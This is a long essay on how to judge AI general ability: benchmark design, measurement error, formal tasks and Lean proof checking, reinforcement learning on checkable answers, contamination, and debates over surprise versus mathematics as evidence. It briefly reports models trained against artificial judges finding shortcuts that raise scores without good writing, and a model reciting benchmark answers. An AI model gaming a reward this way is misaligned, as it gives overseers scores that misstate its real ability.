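# Should AI be judged by what surprises us? Unexpected competence, formal tasks and the measurement of general ability

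## What is being judged when a machine performs well

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems are computer programs that do work that ordinarily requires people to think, such as translating a letter, writing software or proving a theorem. Most of the leading systems in 2026 are large language models, which learn patterns from enormous amounts of text and then, after further training, answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody can yet determine what such a model can do by examining its internal workings, so researchers, companies and governments judge it by its behaviour. That behaviour was hard to interpret in 2026. In November AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had resisted mathematicians since 1859. In the same month *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that the best models still answer inconsistently on questions that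 most people find easy.

Informed people reach very different verdicts on this kind of record. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer, thinks today's language models are intelligent and understand language. Yann LeCun, another pioneer, has ranked current AI below a house cat because it plans and reasons badly. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, attributes such conflicts partly to people using the word "intelligence" for behaviour, for reasoning and for efficient use of resources, even though a system can be strong in one and weak in another.

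### From one success to general ability

*Performance* is what a system did on a given task on a given occasion. *Capability* is what it can do across a stated range of tasks and conditions. *General ability* is capability that extends to many kinds of task, including kinds nobody prepared the system for. We can observe only performance, so we have to infer the other two, which requires assumptions we can't get from the observations.

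*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a philosophical account on which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". A single success is therefore not enough to establish a capability, since it may have been luck, nor is a single failure enough to rule one out. According to *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026), a capable model might miss a question because its output varies by chance from run to run, the wording is ambiguous, or the scoring program misreads the answer. For this reason, the paper treats capability as a regularity that shows up only over many similar cases.

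Collecting many cases works if the errors are random. Test theory for people usually makes that assumption, and Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, spell it out. An observed score $\phi$ is the sum of a true score $\theta$ and an error $\epsilon$:

$$\phi = \theta + \epsilon$$

The error averages zero and has no connection with $\theta$. For a human candidate this is tolerable. People get tired or misread a line, and over a long test the slips roughly cancel. Jo and Wilson argue that AI systems break the assumption, because their errors shift systematically with things that ought not to matter. For question $i$ they write

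$$\phi_i = \theta_i + s(x_i) + r(h) + g(c) + \dots + \epsilon_i$$

where $s$ is the effect of how the question is worded, $r$ the effect of the settings under which the model runs, and $g$ the effect of the surrounding conversation. Running the test a hundred times averages away $\epsilon$ and leaves the other terms where they were. Suppose a model solves a kind of problem only when the quantities appear in the order in which it needs them. If every question on the test has that order, the model gets full marks, and repeating the test will never expose the weakness.

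The step from capability to general ability is longer, because no test contains every kind of task, and the kinds that matter most here are the ones nobody prepared for. Taking this step means assuming that whatever produced success on the tested kinds would also work on the untested ones. Employers often assume this about people. An accountancy firm, for example, will hire a physics graduate who has never seen a balance sheet. But the firm has long experience of which abilities go together in people. Olawale Salaudeen, an organiser of the workshop at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) described in the institute's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026), thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that very different traits explain the behaviour of AI models. If so, the firm's experience with people is a poor guide to AI models.

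### How a benchmark turns answers into a number

Most claims about AI capability rest on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks and describes their common structure. Designers start with an ability too abstract to measure directly, choose tasks to stand in for it and a metric to score the answers, and then make a claim about the ability.

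GSM8K, a widely used benchmark, shows the sequence from ability to score. The ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the tasks are grade-school word problems roughly like this: "A baker makes 48 rolls, sells half before noon and ten more after. How many are left?" The metric is exact match, so a system earns the point only if its final answer is 14, regardless of its working. The score is the share of questions it gets right.

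Each choice made in building a benchmark limits what its score can mean. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that takes its questions from the AIME, an American mathematics contest that bans calculators. The contest's setters pick numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so a high score on the benchmark is little evidence that a model can solve problems with large, awkward numbers.

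Reporting a single number brings in more assumptions. A plain average treats every question as equally informative, as Jo and Wilson point out. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead gives each question a difficulty $b$ and a weight $a$ for how sharply it separates strong candidates from weak ones. The probability that a candidate of ability $\theta$ answers correctly then rises with $a\theta - b$. Two models with the same share of right answers can get different ability estimates if they missed different questions. Which figure is the better measure of capability depends on how capability is defined.

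Scores also depend on the instructions in the prompt, the software around the model and how much computing it may use per answer. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines results from many benchmarks into one scale, but acknowledges that it is unclear what a "capabilities score" of 3 means. Scores are also often reported as a single number without an error bar, and only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

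### Formal tasks and automatic checking

A *formal task*, such as proving a theorem or winning a chess game, has exact rules that can be used to check the answer. Whether a task is formal does not depend on how difficult it is. Noughts and crosses is formal but trivial. Most adults can comfort a frightened child, but this is not a formal task because there are no exact rules for judging whether they did it well.

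Running a small shop is a more awkward case, because shops have accounts that measure profit and loss. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, had an AI run a shop in its San Francisco lunchroom. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the AI lost money in the first phase, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes far below cost. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, November 2026) describes a café that makes fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, the fees for running the AI equal or exceed the takings. The loss can be calculated, but it doesn't establish that Mona manages badly, since a café can also fail because of its street or its rent, and no rule lists what a good manager would have done.

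A program can judge whether a formal task has been done correctly. Chess software can check whether a move is legal and whether a position is checkmate. If a mathematics problem has a number for its answer, a script can compare the number given with the correct one. Automatic checking is less reliable for computer code. A program can run the code on a set of test inputs, but faulty code sometimes passes because nobody tested the input on which it fails.

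Lean, an open-source programming language and proof assistant, lets a computer check proofs that once needed human referees. The author writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's language, and the software checks that every step follows from definitions, axioms or earlier results. One example on Lean's website is a proof that for any number $n$ there is a larger prime. The proof multiplies together all the whole numbers up to $n$, adds 1, and takes a prime factor $p$ of the result. If $p$ were no larger than $n$, it would also divide the product, so it would have to divide 1, which is impossible. This is enough detail for a human reader, but Lean accepts the proof only once the author has justified each inference.

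In Lean, a small core program called the kernel makes the final check of a proof. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to Lean's inner workings, explains that the kernel is small because a reader who trusts it can ignore how anyone found the proof. Guesswork, buggy software or a language model's many wrong attempts during the search don't affect whether the finished proof passes. The kernel is also small enough for outsiders to write their own version and check the same proof independently.

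Lean checks the theorem as the author wrote it, so a mistranslated theorem yields a valid proof of the wrong statement. The checker can also have bugs. In 2026 a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, passed Lean's check because of a bug and failed once the developers fixed that bug.

### Practice on the tasks that machines can check

Developers use automatic checking to train systems as well as to grade finished ones. In *reinforcement learning*, the model makes many attempts, something scores each attempt, and the training adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the domains where a program can do the scoring: mathematics, code, formal logic, factual questions with an answer in a database, and games.

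Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how this worked at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Their model DeepSeek-R1-Zero saw no human examples of good reasoning during this training. For each question it wrote sixteen attempts. A rule-based program rewarded correct final answers (and, separately, the right layout), and the training method compared each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of its group:

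$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Apart from the layout reward, each right attempt earns 1 and each wrong one earns 0. If four of the sixteen are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets a value of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The training makes the model more likely to produce text like the right attempts and less likely to produce text like the wrong ones. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

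If all sixteen attempts fail, they receive equal rewards, and the model learns nothing from comparing them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) identifies this as the main difficulty of the approach, because successes may be rare on hard problems, even though the rewards contain little noise. It also notes that such rewards usually capture only a narrow notion of quality, so developers still rely on human preferences for subjective tasks.

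Guo and colleagues, for example, found it hard to build a dependable reward for writing, because a model trained to score well with an artificial judge tends to find shortcuts that raise its score without producing good writing. In the last stage of training the full DeepSeek-R1, they used such rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps.

Mathematical results can be checked exactly and with little effort, which makes them easy to trust but also makes mathematics one of the easiest things for a model to practise in bulk. Formal tasks are therefore used for both training and testing. A model that does well at them may have a broad ability to reason, an extraordinary amount of practice at this kind of problem, or some of each, and we can't tell which from the score alone.

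### Saturation, contamination and construct validity

A benchmark reaches *saturation* when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, is a standard example. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) checked whether the gap between the top five systems on each of 60 benchmarks was larger than chance variation would produce, and found saturation in nearly half. Saturation isn't always bad news, because on a good benchmark it means that the systems have mastered the task.

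It may also mean that they have seen the answers. *Contamination* is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) counts paraphrases and translations too, so a filter that removes exact matches will miss some of it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) caught one model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, in a blatant case. After solving a HumanEval problem, it went on to write out the next four problems in the set, with their official solutions and even a typing error from the original. Its HumanEval score was 100%. With no credit for the items that it could recite, the score was 3.7%. (The second figure is too harsh as an estimate of ability, since the model might have solved some of those problems without having seen them. But nobody can tell which.)

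*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. A new, secret and very hard test can still lack it. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. They are more cautious about treating it as a measure of logical reasoning, because the problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, and the score combines all three.

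### Where the three views part

People disagree about which performances should count as signs of general ability. One group gives most weight to unexpected competence, meaning success at something observers did not think the system could do, especially if nobody trained it for the task. A second group trusts hard formal tasks, above all mathematics, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's taste or credulity. A third wants to define general ability before any testing starts, arguing that a score has no clear meaning otherwise. This group can point to some evidence of confusion from the Stanford workshop, where the organisers read out provocative claims about AI and asked participants to walk to the part of the room that matched their opinion. The experts spread out widely, and Stanford HAI reports almost no consensus on what "reasoning" means for an AI system.

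A person can hold parts of all three views. The views differ on whose expectations count, since the public may be astonished by a result that a laboratory had expected for a year. They also differ on when surprise is evidence of general ability, because observers can be surprised by a very able system or just by one they knew very little about. And they differ on whether success at mathematics carries over to work that no program can check, such as keeping a café in Stockholm open.

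## The case for judging AI by unexpected competence

The question of whether a machine can do more than its makers put into it is older than electronic computers. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a programmable mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished building. She thought it might one day compose elaborate music, but she also wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". In her view, it could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, so its use lay in making available what they already knew.

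Alan Turing responded to the remark in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), which proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a person in written conversation. He restated Lovelace's objection as the claim that a machine can never "take us by surprise", and replied that machines often surprised him. For example, he might assume that two points in a circuit had the same voltage, forget he had assumed it, and then get an unexpected result.

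Turing knew that critics would say his surprise came from him and give the machine no credit. He answered that finding something surprising always takes a creative act by the observer, whether the surprise comes from a person, a book or a machine. He also thought the objection rested on the false assumption that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. This second point is stronger. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but nobody can tell which openings are good just from reading them.

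### Surprise and originality

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, objects that Turing changed the subject from originality to surprise. Lovelace's notes never mention surprise, and either can occur without the other. Plenty of unrecognised artists have worked in new ways without surprising anyone. A performer who follows a script exactly can astonish an audience, if the scriptwriter intended it. An attentive mother can't predict what her toddler will do next, but she doesn't call the toddler original for that reason.

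Delacroix also separates two kinds of surprise. Trivial surprises come from our limited ability to store and process information. If someone guesses that 23 times 47 is about 900 and a calculator shows 1,081, the surprise is due to bad arithmetic and doesn't show that the calculator is clever. The surprise in Turing's example of the voltages is also trivial. Other surprises make us question our understanding of ourselves or the world.

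Her example of the second kind is move 37 in a 2016 game of the board game Go, played by AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program. No expert had foreseen the move's value, and Go players had to rethink their strategy. Most of the public couldn't have told that move from any other, but they were surprised that a program could surprise the experts. This changed their view of what computers could do.

Even so, Delacroix denies that AlphaGo originated anything. The move was one of many the rules already allowed, and finding it required only what she calls operational autonomy, the kind a pupil has after mastering long division. Creative autonomy is the ability to question the rules and change them. To originate something, on her account, a maker has to challenge people's expectations while remaining intelligible to them, and the result has to influence what others do later.

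That standard is demanding, and much of it concerns what the maker is trying to do, which is hard to infer from a performance. The distinction between the two kinds of surprise is more useful for judging general ability. It rules out the calculator but not AlphaGo, which changed how experts saw Go and could do nothing except play it. Because even a deep surprise can come from a very narrow system, surprise alone isn't enough to show general ability.

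### The Lovelace test

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci made one proposal in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They imagine an artificial agent $A$, its designer $H$ and some output $o$, such as a story. The agent passes if:

1. $A$ produces $o$;
2. $o$ is no fluke of the hardware, and $A$ can repeat the process that led to it;
3. $H$, or someone with $H$'s knowledge and resources, cannot explain how $A$ produced $o$ by appeal to $A$'s architecture, stored knowledge and core functions.

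Bringsjord and Ferrucci built BRUTUS, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. Its stories could impress a reader, but its makers knew where the plots and phrases came from, so it fails their Lovelace Test.

The third condition is stricter than Turing's standard. In a 1951 radio broadcast, he was willing to say that a machine had originated something if it did something interesting that "we had not anticipated". The Lovelace test also requires that the designer still be unable to explain the result after studying it. This rules out Turing's surprise about the voltages, since he could find his mistake by checking. It also rules out a program that prints unpredictable random numbers, since any programmer can explain how it produces them.

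The third condition is a problem because it depends on what the designers can explain, which can change while the machine stays the same. In 2001 it was natural to think of programs that people had written line by line. In a large language model, training sets billions of numbers instead, and the developers can seldom trace even an ordinary reply through all of them. If explaining an output means tracing it in that way, nearly everything a language model writes will pass, but if it's enough to point out that the network learned patterns from text and was then rewarded for right answers, no language model will ever pass. Better tools for studying networks could also turn a pass into a fail without any change in the system's abilities.

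### Success that nobody prepared for

Defenders of unexpected competence today don't need to appeal to originality, because they can argue that general ability has to extend to tasks nobody prepared the system for. Once a test is public, developers can collect similar problems, pay experts to write more, or let the model practise against an automatic checker, as DeepSeek did. If the system then succeeds, we learn that the preparation worked. But if it succeeds at something that nobody trained it for and that informed people thought it couldn't do, we have a sample of the general ability we wanted to know about. This argument, which doesn't depend on anyone being astonished, seems to me the best one for the view.

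In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with fellow AI researcher Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen gives a reason to distrust ordinary successes. A person who could do everything a language model can do could also do a great deal that the model can't. When we see the model perform well, we assume it has the other abilities such a person would have, as the accountancy firm does with its physics graduate.

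Elsewhere he has added that developers train AI on short, clear, measurable tasks, which are also the tasks people find easiest to check. In effect, the training optimises systems to look impressive to us. Developers train systems much less on longer, vaguer tasks, where failures take longer to notice.

He also gives an example of how ignorance can produce amazement. Suppose someone sees a search engine for the first time and doesn't know that people wrote the pages it finds. It seems to them that computers couldn't write a decent poem last year, and now a few keystrokes produce one as good as a well-known poet's. The leap looks enormous until they learn what search is. The example counts against a careless version of the case for unexpected competence, because the person most surprised by the search engine is the one who knows least about it.

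### A forum exchange about mathematicians and toddlers

Members of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, debated this in late 2025. One of them, Yarrow Bouchard, argues in *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* (2025) that the EA movement badly overestimates how close we are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do.

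Another commenter brought up FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. At the time, the best model scored 18% on its top tier. The commenter asked whether she would take a score of 40% as a sign that AI would soon make real contributions to research mathematics.

Bouchard didn't see much of a connection. She said language models had scored above 100 on IQ tests for years but still couldn't do most of what people with such scores can do. A problem may require creativity from a person but not from a computer, as with grandmaster-level chess. An AI that behaved like a playful, curious toddler or cat would interest her far more than one that behaved like a mathematician, and would make her think AGI might be coming soon.

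The other commenter thought the comparison with IQ tests was bad. IQ tests are useful because people's scores correlate with their other abilities, whereas research mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems to resemble their own work. Mathematics also suits this kind of testing unusually well, since much research consists of precisely posed questions, and a system that can prove the right things is already contributing. The commenter added that Bouchard's argument could be used against any evidence short of the finished achievement, so someone who accepted it could never anticipate progress.

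The second commenter has proved right about research mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* reports that by July 2026 AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to the field. It cites the unit distance problem, which is to determine how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. If anything, the commenter was too cautious, having guessed that AI would take six to nine years to produce proofs good enough for respectable mid-ranking journals.

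Bouchard had made no forecast about research mathematics, and said so, so these results don't refute a prediction of hers, though they do count against her doubt that FrontierMath had much to do with research. Her main claim was that success in mathematics might not extend beyond it, much as AlphaFold transformed protein structure prediction without transforming other fields. Proofs alone can't settle whether she was right about that. The other commenter didn't dispute the claim, and thought it coherent to expect real mathematical insight soon and AGI more than twenty years later.

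Earlier in the discussion, though, she had listed the kinds of evidence that would change her mind about AGI and weighted each out of five. She gave the full five to new, correct ideas that AI came up with by itself in science, medicine, philosophy and other fields. She later pointed out that mathematics wasn't on the list. Perhaps it shouldn't have been, but then we need a reason why a new idea in mathematics is so much weaker evidence than a new idea in medicine.

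### Why a toddler?

Part of the reason is *Moravec's paradox*, which Bouchard herself invoked. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could match adults at draughts or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. His explanation was that our ancestors evolved perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, so we don't notice how much work they involve. Abstract reasoning is recent, and we find it hard because we are bad at it. A task's difficulty for people is therefore a poor guide to its difficulty for machines, and we tend to be impressed by the wrong things.

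The paradox doesn't fully explain why AI abilities are so uneven. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview with the mathematician Daniel Litt, the interviewer calls it the typical explanation but notes that AI abilities are also uneven within mathematics. Perception and movement have little to do with that unevenness, but differences in the training data may explain some of it.

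The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had drawn a different line. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he sorted intelligent activity into four areas:

| Area | What it depends on | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Repetition, with no need for meaning or context | Memory games, word-for-word translation |
| Simple formal | Explicit rules that a computer can work through completely | Noughts and crosses, proofs by a mechanical procedure |
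| Complex formal | Explicit rules with too many possibilities to work through | Chess, Go, proofs for which no mechanical procedure exists |
| Non-formal | Meaning and context that nobody has made explicit | Riddles, translating ordinary language, open-ended problems |

Dreyfus thought computers were well suited to the associationistic and simple formal areas, and could make some progress in the complex formal area by ignoring unpromising possibilities. Non-formal activity was beyond the programs of his day and, he believed, beyond the whole approach. People learn such activity from examples and from living in the world, and he doubted that anyone could write it down as rules.

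Dreyfus's division between formal and non-formal tasks was a poor forecast of where computers would stop. Language models translate ordinary language very well, and translation was one of his central non-formal examples. However, he was criticising programs that followed hand-written rules, whereas language models learn from examples, which is how he said people acquire non-formal skills. The division is still useful because a machine can practise formal tasks such as chess and theorem-proving against an automatic checker, but nobody has a scoring rule for a toddler's play. A two-year-old may use a saucepan as a hat, then a drum, then a boat in the bath, without anyone having set a goal or said which use was correct. If an AI did the equivalent in a setting that was new to it, practice against a checker couldn't explain it.

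The toddler therefore matters mainly as an example of how to learn. An AI with only a cat's abilities could do far less than an ordinary chatbot, but it would be news because it would suggest that researchers had found how to make a machine learn from little experience in a messy world. Bouchard's list fits this reading. It gives the full five to progress on problems such as generalisation, learning from less data and learning continually. It gives three to a system that learned the video game StarCraft II to an above-average level purely by trial and error, without first imitating human players and with no more experience than AlphaStar, DeepMind's earlier StarCraft program, had needed.

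This also shows what is wrong with the toddler as a test. Aibo, a robot dog that Sony first sold in 1999, chases a pink ball and charms its owners because Sony's engineers designed it to. Playful behaviour is easy to fake for an audience that wants to see it. We would have to know how the system became playful, and then we would be judging how it learned more than how much it surprised us. The StarCraft item is less charming, but it specifies the conditions under which success would count.

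### The demand for new concepts

Benson-Tilsen's own standard is whether a mind forms concepts for itself. In the debate with Demski, he distinguishes novel ideas, which are new to the world, from *originary* ones, which a mind arrives at by itself. Someone who reinvents the wheel without having seen one has an originary idea, though not a novel one. He thinks children learn mostly this way. A child works out for itself what chairs are, then attaches the word "chair" to that concept. In his view, language models don't do this, and when we ask whether AGI is near, we are asking about the ability to do it.

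This makes him hard to impress with single examples. Readers of an earlier essay of his asked what a language model would have to do to change his mind. One suggested that it might solve a mathematical problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful. He replied that a short script could do as much. It would take two different properties, P and Q, from a list and define a kind of topological space by the rule that any subset with P must also have Q. (Topological spaces are abstract settings in which mathematicians study ideas such as nearness and continuity.) A list of 50 properties would yield 2,450 definitions. One could be "every compact subset is closed", and topologists do study such spaces.

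So a useful new definition isn't enough. The script can't distinguish good definitions from the rest, and the mathematician who reads the printout supplies all the judgement. Benson-Tilsen would be impressed by a language model that had invented one of the usual definitions of curvature before any mathematician did. He would be really alarmed by a model that produced concepts as good as a human scientist's, at a similar rate, in a field that needed them.

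He also proposed training a model on data that leaves out everything about angular momentum but keeps ordinary momentum and rotation. The model would then get some examples and time to think, to see whether it could answer questions about angular momentum. He thought this would require the model to learn something new, whereas learning the category "red and smaller than a microwave" only requires joining two concepts that it already has.

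To see what the model would have to find, take a planet at position $\mathbf r$ from the Sun with momentum $\mathbf p$. Its angular momentum is $\mathbf L = \mathbf r \times \mathbf p$, where the cross product $\times$ is zero whenever the two arrows lie along the same line. If $\mathbf F$ is the Sun's pull, then

$$\frac{d\mathbf L}{dt} = \frac{d\mathbf r}{dt} \times \mathbf p + \mathbf r \times \mathbf F = 0$$

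The first term vanishes because the planet's velocity points the same way as its momentum, and the second because the Sun's pull lies along the line between them. So $\mathbf L$ stays the same even as the planet speeds up and slows down. A model that identified this constant quantity, found that it also helps with spinning tops and skaters, and started to use it would have done something like what physicists did.

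Another reader later doubted that this would be so hard. The reader argued that a reasoning model given several problems in which $\mathbf r \times \mathbf p$ keeps turning up would probably notice the pattern and be able to answer questions about it. Benson-Tilsen went back to his example and called it "very underspecified/confused". It didn't specify whether the experimenters should also delete every later idea whose definition uses angular momentum, or whether they should delete the cross product. Physicists had worked on angular momentum in detail long before anyone set out the cross product explicitly, so it wasn't clear what a model's failure without the cross product would show.

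Kepler's second law illustrates the difficulty. It states that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. The rate at which it sweeps out area is $L/2m$, where $L$ is the size of $\mathbf L$ and $m$ is the planet's mass, so the law amounts to the conservation of angular momentum. If the data includes Kepler's law, the model already has half the answer, but removing the law means removing a good deal of astronomy too. Benson-Tilsen concluded that most concepts are similarly spread across many ideas and a long stretch of intellectual history, so they can't be removed cleanly.

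Demski is less convinced that forming concepts is a barrier. In the same debate he cites an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models only on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. If 2 gives 7 and 5 gives 16, for example, the function might be $3x + 1$. The models could sometimes write code for the function, although that code appeared nowhere in their training data. This is evidence that a model can infer something nobody told it. But $3x + 1$ consists of parts the model already had, so it is more like the small red objects than like angular momentum. Some of Benson-Tilsen's other critics would reply that all new concepts are combinations of old ones, and that clever people are just better at finding the good combinations. If they are right, the two cases differ only in degree.

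The mathematics of 2026 bears on this only indirectly. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on open problems explains that a program must be able to check the solutions, so the problems tend to be concrete and may not call for "theory building". *Mo Putera's Shortform* relays the mathematician Jared Lichtman's praise for a proof by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which he judged to be from "The Book", the imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proofs. The same discussion includes a reminder that mathematical research also means inventing definitions and concepts. A proof checker cannot detect whether an elegant proof contains a new concept.

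A reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay suggested a cleaner experiment. A system would get no human text, only the basic axioms of set theory and perhaps some way to generate its own exercises. The test would be whether it could eventually solve problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Benson-Tilsen agreed that success would be astonishing and wanted to adopt this as his standard example. He was less sure about smaller feats, such as proving one famous theorem, because a single theorem might need very little conceptual work. The proposal's advantage over the toddler and angular momentum examples is that developers couldn't prepare the system by feeding it human mathematics, even if they knew about the test years in advance.

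## The case for judging AI by mathematics and other formal tasks

The reader who wanted to train a system on bare axioms chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as its exam. This was a natural choice because people seldom argue for long about whether a proof is correct, whereas they could argue for years about whether a robot dog is really playful. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, explains that AI researchers like mathematics because it requires exact step-by-step reasoning and a program can verify the result, without expensive trials or anyone's opinion. Lean, one such program, gives the same answer on a proof whether a sceptic or an investor runs it.

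Mathematics has other advantages as a test. Its problems range from school exercises to questions that specialists have failed to answer for decades, so testers can set harder ones as systems improve. Contests publish the scores of their human candidates, which testers can compare with a machine's score. A mathematician can also write a new problem and keep it private, so that it appears in no training data. Open problems don't need to be kept secret, because no solution exists for a model to memorise.

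To judge a system by unexpected competence, we need to know what informed people expected and what the developers trained it to do. Outsiders seldom know about the training. But someone who knows neither can still check a proof. If nobody had proved the statement before, the system must have been able to find a proof, whether or not we call that understanding.

Yang-Hui He (2026) argues in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, a lecture on AI and mathematics, that companies moved into mathematics because they want to sell products whose answers customers can verify.

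### From school exercises to contests

The early tests are history now. In 2019 Google DeepMind released the Mathematics Dataset, more than 100 million questions that a program had generated. One was to find the probability of drawing q, q and l, in that order and without replacement, from the letters qqqkkklkqkkk. Four of the twelve letters are q and one is l, so the answer is

$$\frac{4}{12}\times\frac{3}{11}\times\frac{1}{10}=\frac{1}{110}$$

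The best models of the time got about 35% of such questions right. In 2021 researchers at Berkeley released MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. Skuse reports that an average computer science PhD student scored around 40% on it and the best models scored 5%. Both tests became too easy for the best models within four years, and later tests have become too easy even sooner. The scores below are from the best systems at each date.

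| Test | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics Dataset | About 35% (2019) | Over 90% (2023) |
| MATH | 5% (2021) | 94.8% (2024) |
| International Mathematical Olympiad | 28 of 42 points (2024) | 42 of 42 points (July 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |

When scores climb this fast, the models may have seen the questions before. Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested this for GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from language models. They matched these to GSM8K on the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and how often people solved them. A model that had merely memorised GSM8K would do much worse on GSM1k.

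Some models did worse on the new problems, by up to 8 percentage points. The drop tended to be larger for models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's questions word for word (squared rank correlation 0.36). But the strongest models of the time hardly dropped, and even the most affected ones solved many of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores but was not the main reason for them.

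This kind of check is no longer much use. Leading models solve nearly all grade-school problems, old or new, and it would be very hard to write a second set of research-level problems that matched the first in difficulty. Testers now mostly keep problems secret from the start or use problems that nobody has solved.

### What a gold medal showed in 2025

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a contest for school students with six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four problems, enough for a silver medal. However, people first had to translate the problems into formal language, and AlphaProof took three days to solve its share. A year later, experimental language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five problems in ordinary language within the time limit, scoring 35 points, the minimum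 for gold.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that, because of bad luck with the problems, this was not the clear progress on a fixed scale that it appears to be. An Olympiad typically has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team who rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, gave the 2025 problems ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20, 25 and 50, so none fell between fairly manageable and what he calls brutal.

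Suppose, to simplify, that a system can solve every problem up to some difficulty $d$ and none above it. Five solved problems and one failure then give

$$25 \le d < 50$$

But by May 2025 a Google language model had already solved a US national contest problem rated 30, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. A system with $d = 30$ and a far better one with $d = 45$ would both have scored 35 points at the 2025 Olympiad, so the medal doesn't show whether there had been a great deal of progress since May or none.

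The solutions were no more revealing. The hardest problem that the systems solved concerns functions $f$ on the positive whole numbers for which $f(a)$ divides $b^a - f(b)^{f(a)}$ for all $a$ and $b$. The obvious first step is to set both equal to $n$. Then $f(n)$ divides $n^n - f(n)^{f(n)}$, and since it divides the second term, it must divide $n^n$ too. Trying prime numbers next nearly finishes the problem, and the systems did this. On the sixth problem, which requires real invention, they didn't even find the right answer.

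The problem rated 5 was harder for the models than its rating suggests. It concerns covering a triangle of points with lines, and a person who pictures the triangle can reduce it to a small case in one sentence. The models needed paragraphs of algebra for the same step. Chen's ratings measure difficulty for people, which, as Moravec pointed out, can differ from difficulty for machines.

Epoch AI credits the systems with reliability. Each had one submission per problem, and their five proofs contained no logical gaps, although no program was checking the work. That is an achievement, but a medal is a poor way to report it because it depends on total points, not on which problems earned them. This is why AlphaProof got silver in 2024 despite solving a harder problem than any that the two gold-winning systems solved in 2025.

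### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI released FrontierMath in November 2024, when the best models were nearing the maximum score on older tests. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to the original 300 problems, and leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. Tier 4, a harder set of 50, followed in July 2025. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a Chinese news report, the professors and postdocs who wrote Tier 4 each spent some weeks on a small research project in their own field, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program could check.

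Yang-Hui He was one of thirty people Epoch AI flew to Berkeley to write problems. He explains that each answer had to be a single exact number of about twenty digits or more, however abstract the question. Such answers are practically impossible to guess and can be checked without reading a proof. One public example, by the number theorist Ken Ono, draws on several areas of number theory and has an integer of about seventy digits as its answer.

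All but twelve of the current 338 problems are private, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. During a test, a model can reason and run code, using up to a million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). It then submits a small program that returns its answer, and gets one point if the answer is right and none otherwise.

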